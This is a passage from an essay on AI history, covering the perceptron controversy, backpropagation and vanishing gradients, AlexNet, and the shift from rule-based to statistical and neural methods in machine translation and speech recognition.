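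Planning improved for a related reason. Lighthill had complained that a program searching for a route to a goal needed human estimates of how far away the goal was. By about 2000, planning programs could calculate these estimates themselves. They solved an easier version of the problem in which no action undoes anything (a moved block counts as being in both its old and new positions) and used the length of that solution as the estimate. NASA had already let a planning program briefly control its Deep Space 1 probe in 1999.

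Faster hardware did help in chess, because a program can beat a human without searching to the end of the game. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. It looked only some moves ahead and then scored the position with a formula that its designers had largely written by hand, so it examined only a tiny fraction of the 10¹²³ possible games.

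Mathematicians also began to use proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof. Georges Gonthier completed a checked proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, and in 2014 Thomas Hales's team did the same for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. People still had to find the main ideas and write them out in painstaking detail.

Some later systems hand that part to neural networks. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a game with around 250 legal moves in a typical position. It searched a tree of moves, as chess programs do, but neural networks proposed the moves worth considering and estimated who was winning. They did the work of the rule of thumb that cuts 10 choices to 2, except that nobody had to write the rule. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a network that suggested proof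 steps with a proof assistant that rejected faulty ones, and solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. (The formal checker wasn't essential at that level. A year later, models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary language.)

### A dead end for which goal?

Satisfiability, chess and formal proof have complete rules. A program can check whether a position is checkmate or a proof step is valid without any other knowledge of the world, and both better algorithms and faster computers improve results. Everyday language and common sense have no complete set of rules, so programmers had to supply the missing knowledge by hand. XCON was in between, since its rules were definite but kept changing.

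The combinatorial explosion probably gets too much of the blame for symbolic AI's failure to scale. It was an obstacle to general-purpose reasoning in the 1970s, but researchers later found ways around it on many important problems. They found no comparable way to reduce the work of writing down common sense by hand. Symbolic AI built on hand-written knowledge therefore looks like a dead end as a route to general intelligence, though its methods were a good choice for problems that people could state exactly.

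A defender of Cyc could still object that the project never had a fair test, because Lenat expected the big gains only after the system knew enough to read for itself. The lack of those gains after forty years and 30 million rules is strong evidence against Lenat, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody knew how much knowledge the system needed. Until it reached that point, it could gain thousands of correct facts without showing whether it was getting any closer.

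## Why did neural networks take so long to work?

A machine that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write down its knowledge by hand. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, built a neural network that learned this way in the late 1950s, more than twenty years before the Cyc project began. But no neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin until 2012. Networks with one layer of learned weights could not represent some very simple patterns, and for a long time nobody knew how to train networks with more layers. The training method researchers eventually adopted worked badly in deep networks (those with many layers), and large networks needed more data and computing power than anyone had.

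### What one layer cannot do

Rosenblatt's perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, it outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and no otherwise, where b sets the threshold. If it outputs no when the right answer is yes, its learning rule adds the inputs to the weights. After the opposite mistake, the rule subtracts them.

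The perceptron's learning rule works whenever some set of weights gets every example right. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar reproduce a 1962 proof that the perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes. R is the length of the longest example, treated as a list of coordinates, and γ is the margin by which the best weights separate the yes examples from the no examples. If R is 10 and γ is 0.5, the limit is 400 mistakes, however many inputs there are.

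For some patterns, though, no such weights exist. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input is 1 when on and 0 when off, so the weights have to meet four conditions:

- Both off, answer no: b ≤ 0
- Only the first on, answer yes: w₁ + b > 0
- Only the second on, answer yes: w₂ + b > 0
- Both on, answer no: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the two "no" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so a perceptron can get at most three of the four cases right.

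Adding one hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and the output unit gives each input a weight of 1 and the hidden unit a weight of −2. The output unit's total is then 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases.

Rosenblatt's machine, the Mark I, had intermediate units, but they didn't learn. According to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), it had a grid of 400 light sensors and 512 "association units", each with fixed connections to at most 40 sensors. Only the weights between the association units and the outputs could change.

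Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed machines of this type in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They assumed that each association unit takes input from only a small part of the image, since a unit with access to the whole image could compute the answer alone. They proved that a perceptron can't determine whether the number of black points is odd or even unless at least one unit takes input from the entire image. (Parity is still difficult for networks trained by gradient methods.) They also proved that a perceptron whose units each take input from a small patch can't always determine whether a figure is in one piece.

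The proof about connected figures has the same structure as exclusive-or. It starts with a long figure in two pieces, with ends so far apart that no association unit covers both. A small change at the left end joins the pieces, and so does a small change at the right end, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces. The perceptron adds up evidence from different parts of the image. If each change on its own raises the total past the threshold, both together must raise it further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected.

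None of these proofs covers a network with several layers of learned weights. For those networks, Minsky and Papert had only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they invited other researchers to confirm or reject it.

### The Perceptrons controversy

Most of the leading groups had given up on neural networks before the publication of *Perceptrons*, the book often blamed for killing the field. A review published in 1961 had already used exclusive-or to explain the limits of a single layer. Its author knew that extra layers would remove those limits, but that nobody had a general way to train them. Rosenblatt listed the same difficulty among fifteen open problems in 1962.

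Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford worked for years on training multilayer networks. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". In the mid-1960s he switched to adaptive filters, where the learning rule he had developed for single-layer networks worked extremely well. Engineers later used it in antennas and modems and to remove echoes from long-distance telephone calls. At the Stanford Research Institute, another neural network group was running out of money and ideas. It hired one of Minsky's students, learned the programming language LISP from him, and began work on Shakey, a robot that used symbolic methods.

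Rosenblatt carried on until his death in a boating accident in 1971, but with little money. The Office of Naval Research, his main supporter, made grants of around $40,000 to $50,000 in the 1960s, while the Pentagon's research agency ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions on a project. Rosenblatt never persuaded ARPA to back him. Minsky and Papert wanted to influence where such money went, and Papert later wrote that part of their drive had come from seeing funds and effort wasted on neural networks.

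Rosenblatt's colleague David Block answered the book in 1970. He pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so failing at parity was hardly a fault in a model of human perception. He also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the single-layer machine as a finished product, though its supporters saw it as a first step.

Many people read the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless. In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that this reading became official because symbolic AI was establishing itself, with its own funding and figures of authority. This probably explains the book's reputation better than it explains why researchers left in the first place. Olazaran treats technical superiority as a result of scientific debate, never as the reason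 one side wins. But Widrow told Olazaran that he had stopped working on neural networks because he couldn't train more than one layer. Members of the Stanford Research Institute group hadn't solved that problem either, though the reasons they gave for moving on were that money was running out, each small advance was getting harder, and symbolic methods had begun to interest them more. This evidence suggests that technical failure was a major reason researchers left the field, and that the book then discouraged people from going back.

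### Backpropagation

Training a network with several layers is hard because the examples give the right answer only for the output. When the output is wrong, the hidden units may have contributed to the error, but the example doesn't show which ones or by how much, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

Threshold units made training harder because their output jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect. The slope of the error is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no guidance on how to change the weights. Researchers fixed this by replacing the jump with a smooth curve, usually the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the unit's total input. A small change in any weight then changes the output slightly, and calculus can be used to work out the effect.

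Backpropagation does this by working backwards from the output. Suppose the error rises by 0.4 for each increase of 1 in the network's output, the output unit's curve has a slope of 0.25 at its current position, and a hidden unit feeds into the output unit with a weight of −3. The hidden unit's effect on the error is 0.4 × 0.25 × (−3) = −0.3, so the error would fall if that unit were more active. If the hidden unit's own slope is 0.2 and one of its inputs is 1, the weight on that input has an effect of −0.3 × 0.2 × 1 = −0.06, so the algorithm raises the weight slightly. For a hidden unit that feeds several others, the algorithm adds up the unit's effects through all of them.

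The mathematics was available by 1970, when Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in a Finnish master's thesis, a year after *Perceptrons*. Paul Werbos suggested using it for neural networks in the 1970s, but most researchers only took notice in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published experiments. One of their networks learned exclusive-or after 558 passes through the four cases. Another, with just two hidden units, learned to recognise whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. Minsky and Papert's intuitive judgement had been wrong, but showing this took 17 years because few people were working on the problem.

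### A theorem about three units

Backpropagation was slow, and theorists asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this. In 1988, Blum and Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that even a tiny network can be hard to train perfectly. Their network has any number of on-off inputs, two hidden threshold units and one output unit. Deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, like satisfiability.

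Blum and Rivest's proof starts from a puzzle that theorists already knew to be NP-complete. The puzzle is equivalent to dividing a class into two teams without putting all the members of any group of friends on the same team. Blum and Rivest turned this into training examples by giving each pupil one input. The network must output "no" when only one pupil's input is on, and "yes" when the inputs for a whole group of friends are on or when every input is off.

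Between them, the two hidden units must reject every pupil. But each unit adds up the pupils' weights, so a unit that rejects each member of a group separately also rejects the whole group, which the network must accept. The pupils that each unit rejects must therefore form a permissible team. (A few extra examples rule out other ways of combining the hidden units.) Suitable weights exist if and only if a suitable division of the class exists.

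Stephen Judd had earlier shown that for some networks, even getting two thirds of the examples right is NP-complete. But both results concern the worst possible examples, and Blum and Rivest left open whether theirs held for smooth units. They also found that changing the inputs can make a hard problem easy. A perceptron that also receives the product of each pair of inputs can compute exclusive-or as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. With 100 inputs, this means adding 4,950 more.

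*The hard thing about deep learning* (Zadeh, 2016) describes how, in practice, researchers ignore the hardness results and run gradient descent for as long as they have time. They don't know whether they have found the best weights, but the weights are often good enough. These results were equally true in 1988 and 2012, so they can't explain why training worked so much better in 2012.

### Vanishing gradients

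A more practical obstacle was that the signal in backpropagation can shrink as it travels back through the network. Each step multiplies it by a weight and by the slope of a unit's curve. For a logistic unit with output s, the slope is s(1 − s), which is at most 0.25. If the weights are all 1 and every unit is at its steepest point, the signal shrinks to a quarter of its size at each layer. After ten layers it is 0.25¹⁰ of its original size, or about one millionth.

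The weights near the output then learn at a reasonable speed, while those near the input stay close to their random starting values. The later layers have to learn from whatever the early layers produce. A researcher who added layers to such a network could easily conclude that depth was useless.

Larger weights don't reliably fix this. A weight of 4 would exactly cancel a slope of 0.25, but the slope is that steep only when the unit's total input is zero. Large weights tend to push the total away from zero, and at a total of 4 the slope is only about 0.018. Even with a weight of 4, the signal shrinks to about 7 per cent of its size in one layer. If the weights are big enough and the slopes stay steep, the signal can also explode. Multiplying by 1.5 at each of ten layers makes it 58 times larger.

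A real layer has many connections, so the general result uses ρ, the most that a layer's weights can stretch a signal, and κ, the steepest slope of its units' activation function. In a network with L layers, the error signal that reaches the first layer is at most (ρκ)ᴸ⁻¹ times its original size. If ρκ is below 1, the signal shrinks exponentially with depth.

In his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich, Sepp Hochreiter explained why gradients vanish. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time with the same weights, so learning from something that happened 100 steps ago is like training 100 layers. In 1994, Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published a related analysis of these networks, showing that the conditions that let them store information reliably also make their gradients vanish.

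### The repairs

Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh got round the problem in 2006 by training a network one layer at a time, without labels, so that each layer learned to capture regularities in the output of the layer below. Since every layer had its own training signal, no signal had to travel back through the whole network. They then adjusted all the layers together. Their network misclassified 1.25 per cent of a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits, compared with 1.4 per cent for the best support vector machine (a rival method with much better mathematical guarantees) and about 1.5 per cent for ordinary backpropagation.

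That gain was small, but layer-by-layer pretraining made a bigger difference in another experiment the same year. Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov trained deep networks to compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. Without pretraining, their deepest network produced the average of all the training images, whatever image they gave it. Pretraining looked essential until 2010, when James Martens trained the same kind of network from random weights with a better optimisation method.

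Also in 2010, Xavier Glorot and Bengio traced much of the trouble to the choice of starting weights. A common recipe was to draw each weight at random from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. Such weights have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1/(3n), so adding up n weighted inputs cuts the signal's variance to about a third, and five layers cut it to about 1/243. Glorot and Bengio chose a spread that kept the signal roughly constant both forward and backward through the network. In a network with five hidden layers that classified images of simple shapes, this cut the error from 27 to 16 per cent.

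Researchers also changed the units. A rectified linear unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever it is active, so a signal can pass back through many active units without shrinking on their account. In 2011 Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio compared rectified units with tanh units, which have an S-shaped curve like the logistic one. On photographs of toys, the error rates were as follows:

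| Type of unit | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 19.3% | 17.7% |
| Rectified | 16.4% | 16.5% |

Pretraining helped networks with the older tanh units but made no difference to networks with the newer units. Someone who tested it only on tanh networks would have concluded, correctly for those networks, that it was an important part of deep learning.

Rectified units needed different starting weights. About half of them are inactive at any moment, which halves the strength of the signal, so Kaiming He and colleagues doubled the variance of the weights to compensate. In 2015 they reported that a 30-layer network learned with this method but made no progress with Glorot and Bengio's.

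Later that year the same group tackled a different problem. On a set of small photographs, an ordinary network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on the images used to train it. This was odd because the deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one, with the extra layers passing the signal on unchanged. He and colleagues made that easy by adding the input of each block of layers to its output, so that the block only had to learn a correction. Without these residual connections, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error on a much larger set of photographs from 27.9 to 28.5 per cent. With them, the error fell from 27.9 to 25.0 per cent.

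Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar list residual connections among the solutions to vanishing gradients. The added path adds 1 to the factor by which a block multiplies the backward signal, but they point out that this doesn't guarantee the signal won't shrink. If the block's own factor is −½, the total is ½. But He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause of the trouble in their ordinary deep networks. They had checked the gradients and found them a healthy size, because they were already using another technique that rescales the signals in each layer.

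### ImageNet and AlexNet

In 1989, before these repairs, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs had already trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it had only 9,760 weights to learn. It was trained on 7,291 images and misread 5 per cent of the test digits. Ordinary photographs vary much more than handwritten digits, so learning to classify them required more examples.

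Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs labelled by people recruited online. From 2010 an annual contest used about 1.2 million of these images, in 1,000 categories, for training. A program got five guesses per image, and it made an error if all five were wrong. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used image features designed by hand, and had error rates of 28.2 and 25.8 per cent. The best entry of this kind in 2012 had a rate of 26.2 per cent, so progress with this approach had more or less stopped.

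It came second. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won with a convolutional network later known as AlexNet. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 per cent, or 16.4 per cent without extra training images from outside the contest. The network had 60 million learned weights in eight layers.

Most of AlexNet's parts were old, but they depended on one another. A network that large would have memorised the 1.2 million training images instead of learning general rules, so the team also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies. They used dropout too, switching off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each training step. This reduced memorisation but roughly doubled the number of steps needed. Rectified units made up some of that time. In a test on a smaller network, they reached the same training error six times as fast as tanh units.

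Even so, training took five to six days on two graphics processors, chips that were developed for video games but also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. The network went through the training set about 90 times, processing 108 million images in all. Each image needed roughly 4.3 billion calculations, so training took about 4.6 × 10¹⁷. A fast workstation in 1990 could do perhaps 10 million calculations a second and would have needed almost 1,500 years.

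Each of these ingredients would have looked unimpressive on its own. A deep network trained on a few thousand images memorises them. A network that is too small gains little from a million images, and a fast processor only trains it sooner. This resembles the two-choice trap, where each component lowers the score until the other is present, but with more components, some of which didn't exist yet.

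Not every ingredient was indispensable. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained ordinary networks with up to five hidden layers to read handwritten digits. They used tanh units, random starting weights and plain backpropagation, with no pretraining, and their best network got only 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. But they had a graphics processor and a continuous supply of distorted copies of the training images. With enough computing power and data, they could tolerate small gradients. Faster hardware and techniques for dealing with small gradients could therefore partly substitute for each other.

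### Do winters need two barriers?

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar have tried to turn this kind of history into a general rule by defining three barriers. A representational barrier exists when a type of model can't express the patterns it needs to learn. A computational barrier exists when finding the right settings is intractable. A statistical barrier exists when there are too few examples to guarantee that good results in training will carry over to new cases. They say an approach is in a "winter regime" if it faces at least two of these barriers at once, given the available data and computing power. They claim only that this pattern is compatible with the history and made the leading approaches vulnerable, not that the barriers caused the winters.

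The 1960s fit fairly well if we count all neural networks as one approach, because single-layer machines faced the representational barrier and multilayer machines faced the computational one. But single-layer machines were easy to train and multilayer machines could represent exclusive-or, so neither kind had the other's main problem. The perceptron alone would face two barriers only if we added the statistical one, and a lack of examples was not why perceptrons failed at parity.

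The later period is a tougher test. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar estimate that a guarantee accurate to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 3,200 examples per weight. We can apply that estimate to LeCun's network and to AlexNet:

| | Postcode network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9,760 | 60 million |
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million |
| Images needed for the guarantee | 31 million | 190 billion |
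| Shortfall | About 4,300 times | About 160,000 times |

By this measure, the statistical barrier was far higher in 2012, when neural networks took off. The hardness theorems also still held, as Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar acknowledge. AlexNet was therefore in a winter regime if both barriers count in their formal sense.

They answer that later methods made the barriers less important without removing them. Gradient descent, for instance, seems to tend toward simple solutions that work on new examples, and the classical guarantees don't account for this. They may well be right, but researchers learned this largely by seeing large networks succeed. Nobody in 2011 could have used the two-barrier rule to predict the coming change.

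Their argument also doesn't need two barriers. They conclude that an approach with two barriers must have at least one of three problems: errors it can't remove, training that takes too long, or worthless guarantees. But each barrier produces one of these problems by itself, so one would be enough. And AlexNet worked well even though its guarantees were worthless.

The timing is also awkward for Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar's account. Interest in neural networks revived in the late 1980s, just as the market for expert systems was collapsing, even though the networks of the time were small, slow to train and short of data. Their account can allow for this because they regard the barriers as necessary but not sufficient for a collapse. But a rule that allows both a boom and a slump under the same barriers is little help in predicting when either will happen.

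## What ended the plateaus in speech recognition and machine translation?

Researchers have measured the results of machine translation and speech recognition for decades. Both fields began with hand-written knowledge, then moved to statistics and later to neural networks. In the two-choice trap, a researcher has to accept a lower score before reaching a higher one. If whole fields leave plateaus that way, each new method should have done worse at first than the one it replaced.

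### The first translation machines

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists a computer that translated Russian into English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes how it worked. The program had 250 dictionary entries and six rules, and the organisers had prepared a little over 60 sentences. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for instance, can mean "coal" or "angle". Under one rule, the program checked a code on the ending that followed, and the ending *-a* selected "angle". Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machines might translate important kinds of text within five years, perhaps three.

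In 1952, the Israeli philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. By 1958, according to his survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time people and spent about $3 million a year. Many groups were still aiming at fully automatic, high-quality translation, which he thought was impossible. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he gave the example of the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen here, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. No dictionary contains that fact, and Bar-Hillel dismissed the idea of giving a machine a universal encyclopedia as "utterly chimerical".

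He also warned that early gains were misleading. A program might cut the possible renderings of a 20-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, but the few words still in doubt are the hard ones, and settling them could take many times the effort already spent.

In 1964 the US government asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to evaluate the machine translation research it was funding. The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), led to the loss of that funding. The psychologist John Carroll, a member of the committee, had 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian rate sentences from three human and three machine translations of the same book. On his nine-point scale of intelligibility, the human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30, and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. A score of 5 meant a reader could get the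 general idea only after considerable study. In a separate test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics texts worked 21 per cent more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower.

Human editing made machine translations usable but more expensive than human translation. ALPAC estimated that translating 11 million Russian words would cost about $80,000 by machine alone, $240,000 through a government service that used freelance translators, and $400,000 by machine with human editing. The committee also printed samples from four systems then in use, including one that translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". The sentences in the 1954 demonstration were more readable because the organisers had chosen them.

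ALPAC saw no predictable prospect of useful automatic translation. It recommended supporting linguistics as a science, along with practical aids for human translators. Its first practical recommendation was to develop better ways to evaluate translations.

### Translation by counting

Some groups carried on with hand-written rules. Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project, founded Systran, and the US Air Force began using its system in 1970. The system relied on large dictionaries and rules for analysing sentences, which linguists extended one language pair at a time.

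In the late 1980s, a speech recognition group at IBM tried to build a machine translation system without linguists. Peter Brown and colleagues published their first full account in 1990. To translate a French sentence f, their program searched for the English sentence e with the highest value of P(e) × P(f | e). P(e) is the probability of the English sentence, estimated from English text. P(f | e) is the probability that a translator would turn e into f, estimated from the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament.

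Those records show which sentences match but not which words do. Suppose there are only two pairs, "the house" with *la maison* and "the flower" with *la fleur*. At first the program treats every match within a pair as equally likely. But *la* appears both times with "the", so after one round of counting, "the" has a probability of ½ of producing *la* and only ¼ of producing *maison*, while "house" has a probability of ½ of producing *maison*. In the next round the program therefore calculates that *maison* is twice as likely to come from "house" as from "the", and further rounds strengthen the correct matches. Brown and colleagues set out five increasingly detailed models of this kind in 1993.

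In the 1990 test, the program translated 73 short French sentences of common words. Five per cent of its translations matched the official ones exactly, and 48 per cent were acceptable. A referee of an early version of the work had written that "the crude force of computers is not science."

DARPA then compared IBM's system, Candide, with Systran. Human judges scored French-to-English translations from 0 to 1. In 1993 Candide scored higher than Systran on fluency (0.58 to 0.54) but lower on adequacy, or how much of the meaning survived (0.67 to 0.74). Bar-Hillel had predicted this weakness in his 1960 survey, warning that a program that chose the most frequent translation would produce smooth text with mistakes its readers couldn't detect.

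IBM dropped the project in the mid-1990s. Researchers at a 1999 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University rebuilt the models as free software, and other groups, including Hermann Ney's in Aachen, improved them. The biggest improvement was to translate short sequences of words together instead of single words. In 2003 Philipp Koehn, Franz Och and Daniel Marcu compared the two approaches on French-to-English translation using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The phrase-based system scored about 33, compared with about 28 for IBM's fourth word-based model.

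In a US government test in 2005, Google's phrase-based system had a BLEU score of 51 from Arabic to English, and Systran had 11. BLEU exaggerates this difference, because statistical systems learn to reproduce the word sequences it counts. A study the next year found that human judges rated Systran much higher than its BLEU scores suggested. But by 2007 Google had replaced Systran, which it had been using for most languages, with its own system. For languages with plenty of translated text, statistical systems took about 15 years to overtake rule-based ones.

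### Neural translation

Two Spanish groups tried translating with neural networks in 1997, on small artificial tasks. Researchers returned to the idea in 2014 with far more data and computing power. Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to turn an English sentence into a list of numbers and another to turn the list into French. Training took ten days on eight graphics processors, with 12 million sentence pairs. A single model scored 30.6 on BLEU, compared with 33.3 for a standard phrase-based system. Five models together scored 34.8, but the best system from that year's public contest scored 37.0.

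At the University of Montreal, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio found that one reason for the loss was that a fixed list of numbers held too little of a long sentence. They let the second network use all the original words at each step and give more weight to the relevant ones, a technique known as attention. This raised their score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5, still well below the phrase-based system's 33.3. Most of the remaining gap came from rare words, since their network's vocabulary had only 30,000 words. On sentences without unknown words, it scored 36.2 and the phrase-based system scored 35.6. Researchers soon dealt with rare words by splitting them into common pieces.

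By 2016 neural systems were winning most of the contests they entered. That September, Google published human ratings on a scale from 0 to 6:

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 |

General-purpose language models have since overtaken dedicated translation systems for many languages. In the field's annual contest in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners in nine of eleven language pairs. The organisers subtitled their 2025 findings "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Translations are still worse for languages with little written text. Current models usually interpret the "pen" in Bar-Hillel's toy box example as a playpen, though the example is famous enough to be in their training data.

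### Pierce's letter

In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had chaired ALPAC, turned to speech recognition in a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. The technology was still primitive; in 1967 Science News had reported on a promising IBM device that recognised the words "one" to "nine". Pierce argued that people hear much less than they think and guess the rest. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises him as saying that native English speakers can follow a conversation on a noisy train that a fluent foreigner can't. Pierce concluded that general speech recognition would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also accused the field of deceit and said its researchers were collecting experiences instead of doing experiments.

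Bell Labs stopped its speech research. A few years later, according to Furui, Fumitada Itakura restarted it while on secondment from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Itakura's method compared a spoken word with stored recordings, stretching or compressing time to find the best match.

Meanwhile, other groups were working on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a process that moves through unseen states, such as parts of sounds. Each move has a probability, and so does each noise a state can produce. A program learns these probabilities from recordings and then finds the words most likely to have produced a given stretch of audio.

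James Baker at Carnegie Mellon and Fred Jelinek's group at IBM developed this approach in the early 1970s. It did not immediately outperform the alternatives. In 1983 Lawrence Rabiner, Stephen Levinson and Man Mohan Sondhi at Bell Labs compared hidden Markov models with a method that matched speech to stored recordings, using isolated spoken digits. The models made slightly more errors but needed far less memory and calculation. Within about two years, a better description of the sounds had closed the gap in accuracy. In 1988 Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx, at Carnegie Mellon, recognised continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. It got 96 per cent of the words right when a simple grammar limited which words could follow each other, and 71 per cent without one.

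### The same test for everyone

DARPA resumed large-scale support for speech recognition in the mid-1980s. The linguist Mark Liberman credits Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager, with finding a way around Pierce's accusation of deceit. Every funded group would use the same training recordings, a federal standards agency would score their systems on recordings the groups hadn't heard, and the groups would meet to explain their methods.

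The main score was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn the lights off" and a program transcribes this as "turn lights of", one word is missing and another is wrong, so the rate is 50 per cent.

Shared tests helped because most gains were small. A change that cuts the error rate from 20 to 19 per cent is invisible in a demonstration, but over 20,000 test words it removes 200 errors, and a rival can adopt it the next year. Managers could also see progress in a system that nobody would yet want to use. (Fixed tests can also make it hard to leave an established approach.)

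By the mid-1990s researchers disagreed about whether small gains would be enough to match human accuracy. Two 1995 papers argued that machines made only about ten times as many errors as people, and that steady improvements would close the gap. Levinson, a Bell Labs researcher, replied in *Speech recognition technology* (1995) that the gap was much larger and that the field needed a revolution in its thinking. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, reported remarkable progress over ten years, but even a little noise could still sharply reduce performance.

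### Conversational speech

Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers, was the hardest of the standard tests. A good system got about 45 per cent of the words wrong in 1995. On a test set from 2000, the lowest error rate was 19.3 per cent that year and about 15 per cent in 2004. In 2011, the best systems of the same type were still in the mid-teens. Progress stalled partly because DARPA moved its funding to Arabic and Chinese after 2004 and the official English telephone tests stopped.

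These systems used combinations of bell curves, called Gaussian mixtures, to estimate which state of the hidden Markov model produced each slice of sound. Researchers at Berkeley and Cambridge had replaced the mixtures with neural networks around 1990. Their results were competitive, but the networks had few layers and were slow to train, and most groups stayed with Gaussian mixtures. From 2009, Geoffrey Hinton's students in Toronto tried deeper networks, using the new remedies for vanishing gradients, and took these networks to Microsoft, IBM and Google.

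Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft published the decisive result on Switchboard in 2011. With 309 hours of training speech, their seven-layer network cut the error rate on one test set from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. They also tried an early version of the network at different depths on the test set from 2000, where Gaussian mixtures had an error rate of 23.6 per cent. The network's error rate was 24.2 per cent with one hidden layer of 2,048 units, 20.4 per cent with two and 17.1 per cent with seven, so a researcher who tried only one layer of that size would have found it slightly worse than Gaussian mixtures.

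In 2012 Hinton and colleagues from all four groups published their results together:

| Test | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Telephone conversations, 2000 test set | 23.6% | 16.1% |
| Broadcast news | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| YouTube videos | 52.3% | 47.6% |

In 2016 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.8 per cent on the 2000 test set, compared with 5.9 per cent for professional transcribers. IBM then measured 5.1 per cent for more careful human transcription, so the claim that machines had matched people was premature. In 2025 NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen model had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on clear recordings of people reading aloud, but about 10 per cent on recordings of meetings.

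### Who accepted the losses?

Speech recognition had one more change of method, which brings the total in the two records to six. From about 2014, researchers replaced the hidden Markov model itself with a single network that turned sound directly into text. On Google's voice searches in 2015, such a network had an error rate of 10.3 per cent, compared with 8.0 per cent for the conventional system. By the end of 2017, an improved version had an error rate of 5.6 per cent on a similar test, compared with 6.7 per cent for the conventional system.

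| Change | First comparison with the old method | Main groups that persisted | Time to catch up or overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored recordings to hidden Markov models | Slightly worse on digits | IBM, Carnegie Mellon, Bell Labs | About 2 years from the 1983 test |
| Rules to statistical translation | More fluent, less accurate | IBM, then universities | About 15 years from 1990 |
| Words to phrases in translation | Better | Aachen, Southern California | None |
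| Gaussian mixtures to deep networks | Better with several layers | Berkeley, Cambridge, Toronto | None in 2011, but about 20 years from the first networks |
| Phrases to neural translation | Worse for single models | Montreal, Google | About 2 years from 2014 |
| Hidden Markov models to a single network | Worse | Google and others | About 2 years from 2015 |

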